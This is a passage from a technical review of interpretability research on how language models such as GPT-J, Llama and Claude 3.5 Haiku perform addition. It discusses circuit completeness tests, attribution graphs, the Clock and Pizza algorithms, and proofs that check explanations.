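| Removed (K) | Circuit | Full model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| P | 0% | 100% | 100 |
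| R | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| P and R | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The first row is the keep-only test, and the last is the simplest knockout test, which removes the whole circuit. The account passes both. Only removing P alone exposes Q, because Q also depends on R. The same problem arises with real addition circuits, which usually include the attention heads that bring the operands to the last position. Every way of adding depends on those heads, so removing a circuit that contains them will stop the model adding, whether or not the account includes all the mechanisms.

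Wang and colleagues discovered redundancy by accident when they knocked out all the heads that copy the name "Mary" to the output, and the preference for Mary fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads had taken over the copying. Some of these had been doing a similar job before, but one had been copying the wrong name. An experimenter who patches one head at a time in the intact model would probably underestimate such backups. Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network, causes them. They also think that training is unlikely to produce exact duplicates, and that mechanisms are more likely to look redundant when researchers study a narrow task. For example, two mechanisms might look redundant on small sums when only one of them can handle large sums.

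Nobody can check every subset of a realistic circuit. The GPT-2 circuit has 26 heads and therefore about 67 million subsets, each of which needs a run over many prompts. For 3,200 neurons, the number of subsets has 964 digits. Wang and colleagues instead tried random subsets, then whole classes of heads, and found only small gaps. Then they built up subsets one head at a time, each time adding the head that widened the gap most. This greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, which is large compared with the full model's preference for Mary of 3.56.

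They ran the same tests on a cruder circuit that left out the backup heads. Testing random subsets and whole classes showed that this circuit was less complete, but the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both. The greedy search is much better at showing that something is missing, but only the other tests distinguished the two circuits, so both kinds of search are worth running. A small gap means little unless the researchers say how thoroughly they searched.

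### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, attribute most incompleteness to the way researchers search for circuits. They classify the ways several parts can feed into another. In an AND gate, the receiving part works only if all its inputs are present. In an OR gate, one input is enough, as with P and Q. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes a share.

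Researchers can look for these inputs by removing activity from a run on the right prompt or by restoring it in a run on a different prompt.

| Gate with two inputs | Remove one input | Restore one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Effect disappears | Nothing happens |
| OR | Nothing happens | Full effect returns |
| ADDER | Part of the effect disappears | Part of the effect returns |

Most methods only remove activity, so they can't find every input to an OR gate. If the inputs are P and Q, a method that tests parts one by one will discard P as unnecessary, then keep Q because the output now depends on it (or the reverse, if it starts with Q). Methods that estimate effects from gradients, like the ranking that Kantamneni and Tegmark used for GPT-J, can miss every input to a gate. According to Chen and colleagues, these methods miss OR gates when they estimate removals and AND gates when they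 estimate restorations.

The remedy is to search both by removing inputs and by restoring them. An input that matters only when removed belongs to an AND gate, one that matters only when restored belongs to an OR gate, and one that matters in both cases belongs to an ADDER gate. The two searches need comparable cut-offs, or some ADDER inputs will be misclassified. Chen and colleagues found that OR gates in language models typically join backup paths for one function, while AND gates often join paths for different functions that are all necessary.

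They measure completeness by removing the whole circuit and checking how much the output changes. They point out that this test can also mislead, because a circuit that includes only one input of each AND gate can get a perfect score. Removing that one input is enough to break the gate. Such a circuit would fail the keep-only test, so an explanation needs to pass both tests.

Addition probably involves more than one kind of gate. The rough size of a sum and its last digit work like an AND gate, since neither alone identifies an answer such as 95. Heuristic neurons look more like an ADDER, because each one slightly raises the logits of matching answers. But an ADDER can look like an OR gate if researchers measure only accuracy. Suppose 95 leads its nearest rival by 3 logits, and ten neurons each contribute 0.5 to that lead. Removing any one of them leaves a lead of 2.5 and the same answer,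 so each neuron seems dispensable, but removing seven puts the rival ahead by 0.5. Knockout tests should record the lead as well as the answer.

### Knocking out heuristic neurons

Nikankin and colleagues removed heuristic neurons from Llama 3 8B in two ways. They first took the top 200 neurons from each later layer, 3,200 in total for each operation, and sorted them into types by the pattern that makes them fire. Neurons of one type, for example, fire when the first operand is even.

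In the first experiment, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons of one type to zero and tested the model on 100 prompts that fit the type and 100 that did not. Accuracy on the fitting prompts fell by 29 points on average, from 95 per cent. For most types, accuracy fell less on the other prompts. They give two reasons why the model still got most of the fitting prompts right. Some neurons fail to fire on prompts that fit their rule, and each prompt relies on several types, so the other types can still produce the answer.

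In the second experiment, the researchers chose which neurons to remove separately for each prompt, based on the neuron types that matched it. For 36+59, these would include the types for an even first operand and for a result that ends in 5. The researchers removed the neurons that best fitted the matching types, up to a set number. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of random neurons of other types. They repeated the experiment on versions of Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in its training, and in every version, removing 25 matching neurons per layer took accuracy close to zero.

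Comparison with random neurons is a weak test. A neuron whose rule doesn't fit 36+59 is usually barely active on that prompt, so setting it to zero should do little under almost any explanation. A harder comparison would use neurons that are just as active on 36+59 but have the wrong label.

The near-zero accuracy is more informative because it makes it unlikely that Pythia has a separate mechanism that can supply the answers by itself. Parts that the account doesn't name could still make weaker contributions. Suppose that the matching neurons add 5 logits to 95's lead over its nearest rival, some unnamed parts add 2, and everything else subtracts 4. The model answers 95 with a lead of 3 logits. Without the matching neurons, 95 trails by 2, and accuracy on this sum drops to zero even though the unnamed parts still add 2 logits in favour of the right answer.

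About 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons fitted at least one named type, which leaves nearly 300 that did not. Nikankin and colleagues inspected neurons from this group and found no clear patterns. These neurons may follow rules that nobody thought to list, or they may affect the answer in ways that have little to do with arithmetic. The percentage counts every neuron equally, so the unclassified ones could account for much more than 9 per cent of the effect if they were among the strongest. Comparing a keep-only test of just the classified neurons with one of all 3,200 would measure the unclassified neurons' contribution directly.

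The 91 per cent figure is also generous. Nikankin and colleagues drew up the list of types after looking at what makes the neurons fire, counted a neuron if it matched any type, and required an overlap of only 60 per cent. Some neurons would probably qualify by chance, and running the same classification on scrambled activity would help estimate how many. They acknowledge that their types reflect patterns people find easy to recognise.

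### The 28 neurons in layer 18

Feucht and colleagues selected neurons by what they write to the residual stream. They first used distributed alignment search, an optimisation method that looks for a small set of directions with a particular property: copying the activity along those directions from one prompt into another also transfers the sum. For addition, they used 16 directions at layer 18. They then scored every MLP neuron in that layer by how much of its output vector d lies along these directions, which form the columns of a matrix R:

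$$\omega = \frac{\lVert R^{T} d \rVert}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector would score about √(16/4096), or 0.06. Feucht and colleagues kept the 28 neurons that scored above 0.4, a threshold they chose by eye from the distribution of scores on the addition task. A score of 0.4 is far above chance, but it means only 16 per cent of the vector's squared length lies along the chosen directions. A neuron just below the threshold could still contribute to the sum, and so could a large group of neurons that each write a little.

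They tested the 28 neurons by zeroing them, by zeroing all the other neurons in layer 18, and by reversing the sign of the 28 neurons' activity. The table gives accuracy on sums of two numbers from 1 to 100, and on questions about which month comes a given number of months after another.

| MLP neurons in layer 18 | Addition | 1 to 12 months later | 13 to 24 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All intact | 94.6% | 81.3% | 64.9% |
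| Only the 28 | 86.4% | 77.8% | 70.8% |
| All but the 28 | 24.1% | 36.8% | 23.6% |
| Signs of the 28 reversed | 3.0% | 14.6% | 16.3% |
| Chance | 0.5% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

A drop from 95 to 24 per cent is a large effect for so few neurons, and it shows that Llama depends on them for most sums. But 24 per cent is far above chance, so the model can still do nearly a quarter of the sums without them. Other neurons in layer 18, or other layers, may be responsible. The result for reversed signs shouldn't count as a more thorough removal, because reversing the neurons' activity pushes the model towards wrong answers.

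On the questions about 13 to 24 months, the model does better with only the 28 neurons than with all of layer 18. Something else in that layer makes the model do worse on those questions, and a complete explanation of how the model answers them would have to include it.

The experiments left every other layer intact, so they support only the claim that these 28 neurons account for most of what layer 18's MLP contributes to addition. They don't show that the rest of the model only delivers the operands and reads out the result. Feucht and colleagues place the start of the computation earlier. They detected Fourier features of the sum from around layer 15, where the operands reach the last position. Testing whether layers 15 to 17 do part of the addition would require ablating their neurons too.

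Keeping only the 28 neurons lowers accuracy by about 8 points, mostly on sums in which both operands are large. If all of the loss fell on sums with both operands above 50, a quarter of all sums, accuracy on those would drop by 33 points. Feucht and colleagues suspect that the cause is missing neurons with long periods. If so, lowering the threshold in steps should add such neurons and restore accuracy on large operands.

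### The graph for 36+59

Researchers at Anthropic have tried to show the unexplained part of a computation in the explanation itself. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how they train a network of features to replace the MLP neurons. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training rewards reproducing the MLP outputs with few features active at once, which tends to make the features easier to interpret. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

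The imitation is imperfect. For Haiku, the reconstruction error is about 22 per cent on a normalised scale. In a smaller, 18-layer research model, the best replacement gave the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts. (The researchers had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident.)

To study one prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement model. At each layer and token, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and its imitation. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each head draws from each token, at their original values. The resulting local replacement model matches the original model's output exactly. An attribution graph is a diagram of this local model, with active features as nodes and their effects on one another as connections. The corrections appear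 as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation.

The exact match is not evidence that the graph is complete, because the error nodes guarantee the match. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match also holds only for the prompt being analyzed. The error nodes' corrections for 36+59 would be wrong for 36+58.

In the graph for 36+59, Ameisen and colleagues found three routes: one for the rough size of the answer, one for the last digit, and one that works at an intermediate precision. The common summary of this account leaves out the intermediate route. The last-digit route depends on a feature that fires when one operand ends in 6 and the other in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5.

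Ameisen and colleagues then tested the graph on Claude itself by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing the last-digit features disrupted the last-digit route and left the rough size mostly intact, as the graph predicts. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should give 92, but Claude answered 91. They warn against reading much into these numbers. The mismatch could mean that the graph is missing something, or only that reversing a feature is a crude way to remove it.

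### How much of a graph the features explain

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. Both start from the strengths of the connections into each node, scaled to add up to 1. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that can be traced back to the prompt through features. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of each node's direct input comes from something other than an error node, with more weight on nodes that influence the answer more.

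For example, suppose the answer gets 80 per cent of its input from one feature and 20 per cent from an error node, and that feature gets 70 per cent of its input from the prompt and 30 per cent from another error node. The scores are

$$\text{replacement} = 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56 \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.7}{1 + 0.8} \approx 0.76$$

If each step in a five-step chain got 20 per cent of its input from errors, the completeness score would be 0.8 and the replacement score 0.33. The replacement score is therefore the better guide to whether someone can follow a computation from beginning to end.

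One graph that the researchers present as representative has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Pruning a graph to make it readable lowers the scores. On a prompt about an acronym, the completeness score fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 nodes, at the default setting. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for building such graphs, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Those scores come from different models and prompts, so they don't show that the graph for 36+59 is more complete than it seemed.

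The published diagram for 36+59 is even simpler than a pruned graph, which is itself a partial description of the model. The researchers grouped similar features by hand and showed only the groups they considered noteworthy. They chose not to score such diagrams because the diagrams often leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features for "this is a math problem".

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that its graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried, that the published examples are successes, and that even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they can show that information about 36 reached the "=" token, but not why the attention heads moved it there. They also leave out inactive features, even when the answer depends on something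 having suppressed them.

A feature might also do something in the local replacement that nothing in the original model does. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by making the same change in both. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences then grew from layer to layer. Some of the apparent agreement in their other experiments is automatic because the editing method holds the earlier layers fixed, as Lindsey and colleagues explain. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's answers as the most important evidence, which is a good reason to give more weight to the answers 98 and 91 than to changes in other features.

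### Outside checks of attribution graphs

The most direct outside check uses a different numerical task. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained replacement features for GPT-2 Small and examined prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 11. Earlier work had already identified MLP neurons that do this, so the paper could compare its features with those neurons.

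The features Goodfire found only partly matched the earlier work. Some promoted larger years, but some of the most influential barely depended on the starting year. One strongly promoted years above 60 whatever the input. Another affected the output only when the starting year was 11, like an entry in a lookup table. A feature for odd and even numbers had no clear counterpart in the earlier work. Goodfire suggests that choosing features from a single prompt may have brought in some distracting ones.

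This matters for 36+59 because lookup features are central to that account. If the method tends to turn a smooth computation into many narrow lookups, the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" might partly reflect the method. But Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in tables of astronomical measurements and in journal citations, where the next number should end in 5 because it is the sum of numbers ending in 6 and 9. In one citation, replacing the feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changed Claude's prediction from 1995 to 1998. So the feature clearly has a role in the original model, though it is harder to establish whether Claude treats "6 plus 9" as a separate unit.

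Other recent work tests whether the replacements are accurate or useful, not whether they are complete. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports that a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the same top token as the original 98.7 per cent of the time. The prompts did not involve arithmetic, and the gap between this figure and the 50 per cent above shows how much such results can vary with the model, the replacement and the prompts. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph*, a classifier learned to detect faulty reasoning steps from the structure of their attribution graphs. The graphs must therefore contain real information about the computation, but a classifier could still succeed with graphs that have large gaps. The signs of error also differed between tasks, so success on one kind of reasoning is weak evidence of how well a graph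 describes addition.

### Reporting the unexplained remainder

Researchers should report how much of the answer their explanation leaves out. For direct effects on the logits, they can work this out almost exactly, because the final vector is the sum of what every part of the model has added to it. They can split 95's lead over its nearest rival into contributions from parts the explanation names and parts it doesn't. They should report the unnamed contributions for and against 95 separately. In the earlier example, unnamed parts add 2 to 95's lead and subtract 4 from it. From the net figure of −2 alone, a reader couldn't tell that some unnamed parts help the model to add.

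A split of this kind misses indirect effects, so the account also needs knockout results. These should include the accuracy and lead that remain after removing the circuit, alongside the values expected by chance. The researchers should also report the largest gap they could find between the circuit and the model, and how they searched for it. It helps to remove the suspected adding parts while leaving the attention heads that supply them in place, because removing those heads would also disable any backup. An attribution graph should come with scores for the pruned and grouped version that readers see. For heuristic neurons, it is useful to report what share of the total effect comes from unclassified neurons.

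*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) found that a small part of a model, mostly in its early layers, can reconstruct the most probable part of the full model's output. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how much is missing.

Finally, researchers should check which sums the explanation leaves unaccounted for. For the 28 neurons in layer 18, they could start with the 24 per cent of additions that Llama still gets right without them. If these are mostly small or common sums, the model may have memorised them elsewhere. If they are spread evenly over the whole range, the model is more likely to have a second general way of adding, which the explanation would need to cover.

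## Explaining how the two numbers become a sum

A circuit can pass the keep-only and knockout tests even if nobody knows how it adds, because neither test measures what the circuit's parts compute. Explaining the computing step requires identifying the operation that turns representations of 36 and 59 into a representation of 95, and showing that the parts named in the explanation perform it.

A model can easily add two vectors, because attention heads can write both operands into the same residual stream. This gives the right sum on the straight-line part of a helix, where the entries 36 and 59 add up to 95, but not on the circles, because the cosines of two angles don't add up to the cosine of their sum. Preliminary results from Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that GPT-J would be considerably less accurate if it added along the line, because the line is noisy. So the circles probably matter,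 and an explanation that uses them has to include the non-linear step that combines the two angles.

Researchers have explained this step best in small networks trained only on arithmetic. Those explanations set a standard for accounts of large models.

### Clock and Pizza

Most of this work is about modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Ordinary addition contains a case of it, since the last digit of 36+59 is 6+9 with a wrap-around at 10. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers (small networks built like language models) on modular addition and discovered the original Clock algorithm, which gets the angle of the sum from products of sines and cosines:

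$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

On the circle of period 10, 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°, so

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) \approx (-0.81)(0.81) - (-0.59)(-0.59) \approx -1$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) \approx (-0.59)(0.81) + (-0.81)(-0.59) = 0$$

The point (−1, 0) is at 180°, which is the position of 5. The network then compares this point with the position of each candidate answer c and gives c a score of cos(2π(a+b−c)/T). Here 5 scores 1, while 4 and 6 score 0.81. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the networks Nanda and colleagues studied used three to eight frequencies, each with its own circle. Only the right answer gets the top score on every circle, so extra circles separate it from its neighbours.

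The Clock multiplies something that depends on one operand by something that depends on the other, which attention can do. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when attention can't do this. They trained networks to add with a wrap-around at 59, and in some of them they fixed the attention so that every token always got the same weight. These networks learned a different method, which they call the Pizza algorithm.

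The Pizza algorithm starts from the same positions on the circle but takes the point halfway between them. For 6 and 9 that point is (0, −0.59). For 7 and 8 it is (0, −0.95), and for 1 and 4 it is (0, 0.59). All pairs whose sum ends in 5 fall on this vertical line, and every other last digit has its own line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The remaining problem is that pairs with the same answer can lie on opposite sides of the centre. The network solves it with absolute values. In a simple version, with x and y as the coordinates of the halfway point, it computes

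$$x' = |x| - |y| \qquad\qquad y' = \frac{|x+y| - |x-y|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

For both 6+9 and 1+4 the result is (−0.59, 0), which points at 5. An MLP can compute absolute values easily, and the method requires no multiplication of the operands. The score of an answer c is approximately

$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi(a-b)}{T}\right| \cos\frac{2\pi(a+b-c)}{T}$$

The algorithm's weakness is the factor on the left, which is 0.95 for 7+8 and 0.59 for 6+9, but zero for 0+5, because 0 and 5 are on opposite sides of the circle. The pairs 0+5, 1+6 and 2+7 all have the centre as their halfway point, so this circle doesn't distinguish them, even though their sums end in 5, 7 and 9. The network has to rely on its other circles for these pairs.

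Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to distinguish the two algorithms. They checked whether the logit of the right answer depends on a−b, as it should under Pizza. They also compared the effects of small changes to the two operands' vectors. Pizza averages the vectors, so the same change to either one has the same effect, which is generally not true of Clock.

| Measurement | Fixed attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
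|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two operands' effects (1 = identical) | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Variation in the right answer's logit among sums with the same a−b, relative to all sums | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention. They found a sharp transition between the two algorithms, and signs that some networks use both. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks, and roughly 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. Some of the others placed them on a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for later work.

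Clock and Pizza networks begin with the same circles and can end with the same correct answers. Finding circles for the operands and the sum in a language model therefore isn't enough to tell which algorithm connects them.

### What the neurons do in between

Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP in a Pizza network on every possible input and confirmed that it doubles the angle. That shows what the MLP computes, but not how. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) that the MLP had remained a black box. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) nevertheless cites Zhong and colleagues' early work when it describes the algorithm for modular addition as fully reverse-engineered.

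Yip and colleagues explained it for Pizza networks. They found that each neuron responds to a wave with a particular phase φ, and that its effect on the logits is a wave with the phase 2φ. The sum over many neurons approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \varphi\right)\right] \cos(wc + 2\varphi)\, d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

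Here w is 2π/T, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The formula leaves out the factor that depends on a−b. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron acts as one of the rectangles used to approximate the area under a curve. For 6+9 and the answer 5, the exact area is 0.67. Eight neurons with evenly spaced phases would give 0.79, and sixteen would give 0.69.

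The network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely had 512 neurons and four main circles. Its sums differed from the exact integral by 3 to 5 per cent on average, depending on the circle. They repeated the analysis on 151 networks trained from different random starting points. In 100 of these, each neuron wrote at the same main frequency it read. The error was below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the circles in those 100 networks. The explanation therefore holds for many Pizza networks, but not all.

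Yip and colleagues also explained why the Clock formula fitted the main network's logits better than the Pizza formula did, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86 (1 would be a perfect fit). Each neuron has a weaker wave at twice the main frequency. That wave favours the right answer where the Pizza factor is close to zero, which hides the Pizza algorithm's weakness. Someone who compared only the logits with the two formulas would have wrongly concluded that this network used the Clock.

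### Turning an explanation into a proof

Yip and colleagues also tested their explanation by using it to prove a limit on the approximation's error. From the phase and weight of each neuron, they could bound the error for all inputs without running the MLP on any of them. The proved limits were 48 to 70 per cent of the size of the signal, far looser than the true error of 3 to 5 per cent. But a proof that ignored the network's structure would have had to check far more cases to get below 100 per cent.

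The method comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, not to add, and proved minimum accuracies for them in several ways. The networks give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copy the number that gets the most attention.

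| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every possible input | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
| Split the network into three paths and check each one | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation to check fewer cases | 70.2% | about 2 million |

The first proof requires no understanding of the network. The others are shorter because the explanation lets them skip cases. For example, if the order of the numbers hardly affects the network, the proof can treat all orders together. When an explanation is wrong or incomplete, the proof has to allow for more possible errors, which weakens its guarantee.

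The guarantee can also be poor because the worst cases for the unexplained parts add up. Suppose the explained parts of an adding network give 95 a lead of 3 logits, and each of ten unexplained parts can change that lead by up to 0.5. On real prompts their effects might mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for all ten reducing the lead at once, which would leave 95 behind by 2 logits. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation of worst cases as a key challenge, and it would be far more serious in a model with 32 layers.

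Such a proof is useful for testing the explanation, not for measuring how accurately Llama adds numbers up to 100, since running all 10,000 sums is easy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that researchers can use a proof to grade an explanation regardless of how it was found. They can also use proofs to compare rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) does this for two explanations of networks that perform a broader family of operations, including modular addition. For one of the networks, the proof based on one explanation guaranteed 100 per cent accuracy, while the proof based on the other gave no guarantee.

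### Carrying and borrowing

Modular addition has no carries, so an explanation of it leaves out a large part of ordinary addition. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* reports that in two-layer networks, the first layer mostly adds the digits in each column, attention in the second layer determines which columns need a carried 1, and the last MLP adds it.

Quirke and colleagues tested a more detailed algorithm on their 46 networks. In this algorithm, a column whose digits sum to 9 is uncertain until the columns to its right determine whether it carries. Subtraction works similarly. A column has to borrow if its top digit is smaller than the bottom one, doesn't if the top digit is larger, and is uncertain if the two are equal. In 325−329, the hundreds and tens are uncertain, and the units must borrow. The borrow passes through all three columns, which the network uses to determine that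 the answer is negative. It then subtracts the top digits from the bottom ones and gets −004.

Of the 46 networks, 29 got fewer than ten problems wrong in a million. Twenty-seven of these can add, and some of those can also subtract. An automated search found every step of the algorithm, in a workable order, in all 27. The steps didn't always use the same attention heads, and some networks had more spare copies than others.

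Finding a step's result inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it, so Quirke and colleagues also ran patching experiments on four of the networks. When they changed only the carry that decides one digit of the answer, only that digit changed. For example, in 555+448=1003, removing the carry into the hundreds column at the point where the network produces the hundreds digit should turn the answer into 1903. Patches that didn't change the deciding carry had no such effect. When they moved the carry signal gradually from one value to the other, the answer digit switched abruptly, as it should if the network represents a carry as either present or absent.

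In a keep-only test on a five-digit network, 48 of its 152 parts retained 94 per cent of its accuracy when the other parts' values were replaced with averages, and 62 per cent when they were replaced with values from different prompts. A random set of 48 parts retained none. In the same test on a six-digit network that also subtracts, the mapped parts retained only about half of the accuracy on subtractions with positive answers. Adding roughly ten attention heads raised this above 94 per cent. The search had missed these heads because they carry the borrow redundantly, so removing any one of them has almost no effect.

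Even this explanation is incomplete. Quirke and colleagues show that the resolved carry reaches the answer and changes it, but they don't show that any one head selects the column that determines the carry. They also don't claim that larger models work the same way.

### GPT-J before and after the sum

Kantamneni and Tegmark divide addition in GPT-J into four stages. Much of their evidence comes from comparing a model component's output with helices for the operands and the sum, and from measuring how much of that component's effect on the answer is direct and how much passes through later components.

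| Stage | Where | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Represent each operand as a helix | On the operand's own token | A fitted helix can stand in for the real activity |
| Move the operands to the last token | Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14 | 11 of the 20 most important heads output mainly the operands' helices, which later MLPs use |
| Build the helix of the sum | MLPs 14–18, with a few heads | Their outputs match the sum's helix increasingly well, and most of their effect is indirect |
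| Turn the sum into logits | MLPs 19–27, with a few heads | More of their effect on the answer is direct |

The inputs of individual neurons change in the same way around layer 19. Important neurons mostly read waves in a and b in the earlier MLPs and waves in a+b in the later ones. This is good evidence that the sum appears between layers 14 and 18.

Kantamneni and Tegmark say they do not know exactly how GPT-J forms the sum's helix. They suspect that it uses the identity for cos(α+β), but they could not isolate that computation, so the name "Clock" is partly a hypothesis. The evidence establishes helices for the operands before this step and a helix for the sum after it, but the Pizza algorithm would produce the same pattern. GPT-J's MLP neurons can't directly multiply one operand's wave by the other's. Each neuron applies a fixed non-linear function to a weighted sum of its inputs, which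 is also how the MLP in a Pizza network works.

Work on small networks suggests a way to test whether the model uses the Clock or Pizza. The sums 47+48, 36+59 and 45+50 all equal 95. If the model uses the Clock, the part of the sum's helix with period 10 should be equally strong for all three. If it uses Pizza, the strengths should be proportional to 0.95, 0.59 and zero, respectively. A researcher could measure this after layer 18 for many such groups of sums. A clear dependence on a−b would be evidence against the Clock, but finding no dependence would not rule out Pizza, because extra waves almost hid the dependence in Yip and colleagues' network.

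The heuristic account has a similar gap. Nikankin and colleagues describe neurons that fire when the result has a certain property, but such a neuron needs access to the result. For a rule such as "result between 150 and 180", a neuron could add or subtract the operands along the line and respond when the total is in range. A rule such as "result ends in 5" is harder to explain, because the neuron would need either a sum formed earlier in the model or its own way to combine the operands' last digits. The account of Claude 3.5 Haiku offers an explanation for that case, a lookup table that specifies how two last digits produce the last digit of the sum. One feature responds to a final 6 together with a final 9, and about 55 such features would cover every pair of last digits.

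### Inside the 28 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B

The most detailed account of the computing step in a large model is the one by Feucht and colleagues. It helps that Llama's MLPs have multiplication built in. Each neuron has three vectors, called gate, up and down. If h is the residual stream, the neuron computes

$$\text{activation} = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot h) \times (u \cdot h)$$

and adds its down vector, multiplied by this activation, to the stream. SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. If the gate vector g reads one operand and the up vector u reads the other, the neuron multiplies a function of a by a function of b, which is just what the Clock identity requires.

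Some neurons do almost exactly this on questions about what time it will be some number of hours after a starting hour. The gate of neuron 8887 responds if the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its up vector responds if the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Six hours after 15:00 meets both conditions, and the sum, 21, also leaves a remainder of 1. Feucht and colleagues call a neuron "split" if its gate and its up vector each overlap with one operand's directions at least 50 per cent more than with the other's. On the hours questions, 17 of the 28 neurons are split. In "mixed" neurons, each vector reads both operands.

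Each neuron's down vector is an arrow with a fixed direction on the circle for its period. The neuron's activation sets the arrow's length, and a negative activation reverses it. The arrows of all the neurons with the same period add up to one arrow that points at the sum, so no single neuron has to identify the sum. For example, on the circle of period 5, if two equally active neurons have arrows pointing at remainders 1 and 3, their arrows add up to one that points at 2.

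Feucht and colleagues illustrate this with the question of what time it is four hours after 18:00. The table gives each number's remainder and, in brackets, its angle.

| Period | 18 | 4 | Sum, 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (0°) | 0 (0°) | 0 (0°) |
| 5 | 3 (216°) | 4 (288°) | 2 (144°) |
| 10 | 8 (288°) | 4 (144°) | 2 (72°) |
| 20 | 18 (324°) | 4 (72°) | 2 (36°) |

In each row, the angles of 18 and 4 add up to the angle of 22 after removing any full turns. On all four circles, the neurons' combined arrow pointed roughly in the direction given in the last column.

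These four circles can't distinguish 22 from 2 or 42, because the numbers differ by multiples of 20. The neurons with periods of 50 and 100 could, but they were almost inactive on this prompt. Some other part of the model must therefore rule out 2, which is also a valid hour.

The two period-2 neurons offer a way to test this account. One is active when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers make an even sum. They push the residual stream in opposite directions. If the small circles refine an estimate that the larger ones leave imprecise, removing these two neurons should make the model confuse neighbouring answers. When Feucht and colleagues set both to zero at the last token, probability did move from the correct answer to neighbours of the wrong parity (13 and 15 for a sum of 14). This result supports the proposed role of the period-2 circle, because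 from a list of important neurons we could have predicted only that the model would get worse. It is still unclear from the description of the two neurons what marks the sum of two odd numbers, such as 37+59, as even.

### Plain addition in Llama

The split neurons are the clearest part of this explanation, but they appear only on the questions about months, weekdays and hours. On prompts of the form a+b=, all 28 neurons are mixed.

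Feucht and colleagues suggest that this may be because the operands are already partly combined when they reach layer 18. They used distributed alignment search to look for directions that carry only one operand. Copying the activity along these directions just before the layer-18 MLP replaced the chosen operand in 93 to 99 per cent of attempts on the other tasks, but in only 62 to 64 per cent on plain addition. After the MLP, they could replace the sum in 97 per cent of attempts. If earlier layers have already started to combine the operands, the 28 neurons only finish the addition, and the account doesn't describe how it starts. The operands may instead still be separate but spread over more than the 16 directions the search allowed.

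Mixed neurons can add too, but the mathematics is different. Suppose a neuron's gate and up vectors each read the two operands equally, as waves with period T, and ignore SiLU for simplicity. Their product then contains the term

$$2\cos^2\!\left(\frac{\pi(a-b)}{T}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T} - \theta\right)$$

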